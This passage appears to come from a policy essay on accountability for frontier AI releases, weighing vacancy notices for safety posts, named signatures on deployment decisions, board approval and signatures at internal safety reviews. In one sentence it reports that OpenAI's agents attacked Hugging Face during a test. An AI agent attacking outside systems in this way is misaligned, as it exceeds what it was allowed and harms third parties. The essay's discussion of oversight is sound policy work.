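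A vacancy notice reveals no new name, so it adds almost nothing to the threat of harassment. Such a notice would have settled whether OpenAI had abolished the post of Head of Preparedness in 2025 or was leaving it empty. A rule requiring these notices would need a deadline, perhaps the four business days that US securities law allows for reporting an executive's departure. It would also have to cover posts that a company merges or drops from its framework, or a developer could avoid an embarrassing notice by deleting the title. If developers also had to tell a regulator confidentially who held each post, the public would know when a post was empty and officials would know who held it the rest of the time.

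A named signature would disclose the most about a particular decision. It would show whether the chief executive approved a model or delegated the decision. It would also expose the signer the most, which is partly why US accounting firms opposed a similar requirement.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund came closest to proposing this for AI in their commentary for GovAI. They suggested that Anthropic could require its board to approve any model above a certain capability level before deployment, and thought this would "meaningfully increase accountability" with a fairly small burden. They did not ask the company to publish the approvers' names, but the names of Anthropic's directors are already public.

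Share sales are a closer comparison than auditing in one respect, because the company's own leaders sign the prospectus. The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out in September 2026 that Anthropic's officers and directors would have to sign the prospectus telling investors about the company's risks. No law was found that requires any of them to sign a statement that a particular model is safe enough to release.

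A signature at release would also come too late for some decisions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a signature on a public release would not have shown who authorised the test. In its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI says that a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by its own employees, and another to move from there to public release. A signature at each review would cover the earlier decisions.

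Anthropic would have to adapt the idea too. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and one report can cover several models. Between reports, it may start using a new model internally and explain in the next report how it made that decision. If the CEO and the RSO signed only the reports, their signatures could appear months after Anthropic's staff began using the model.
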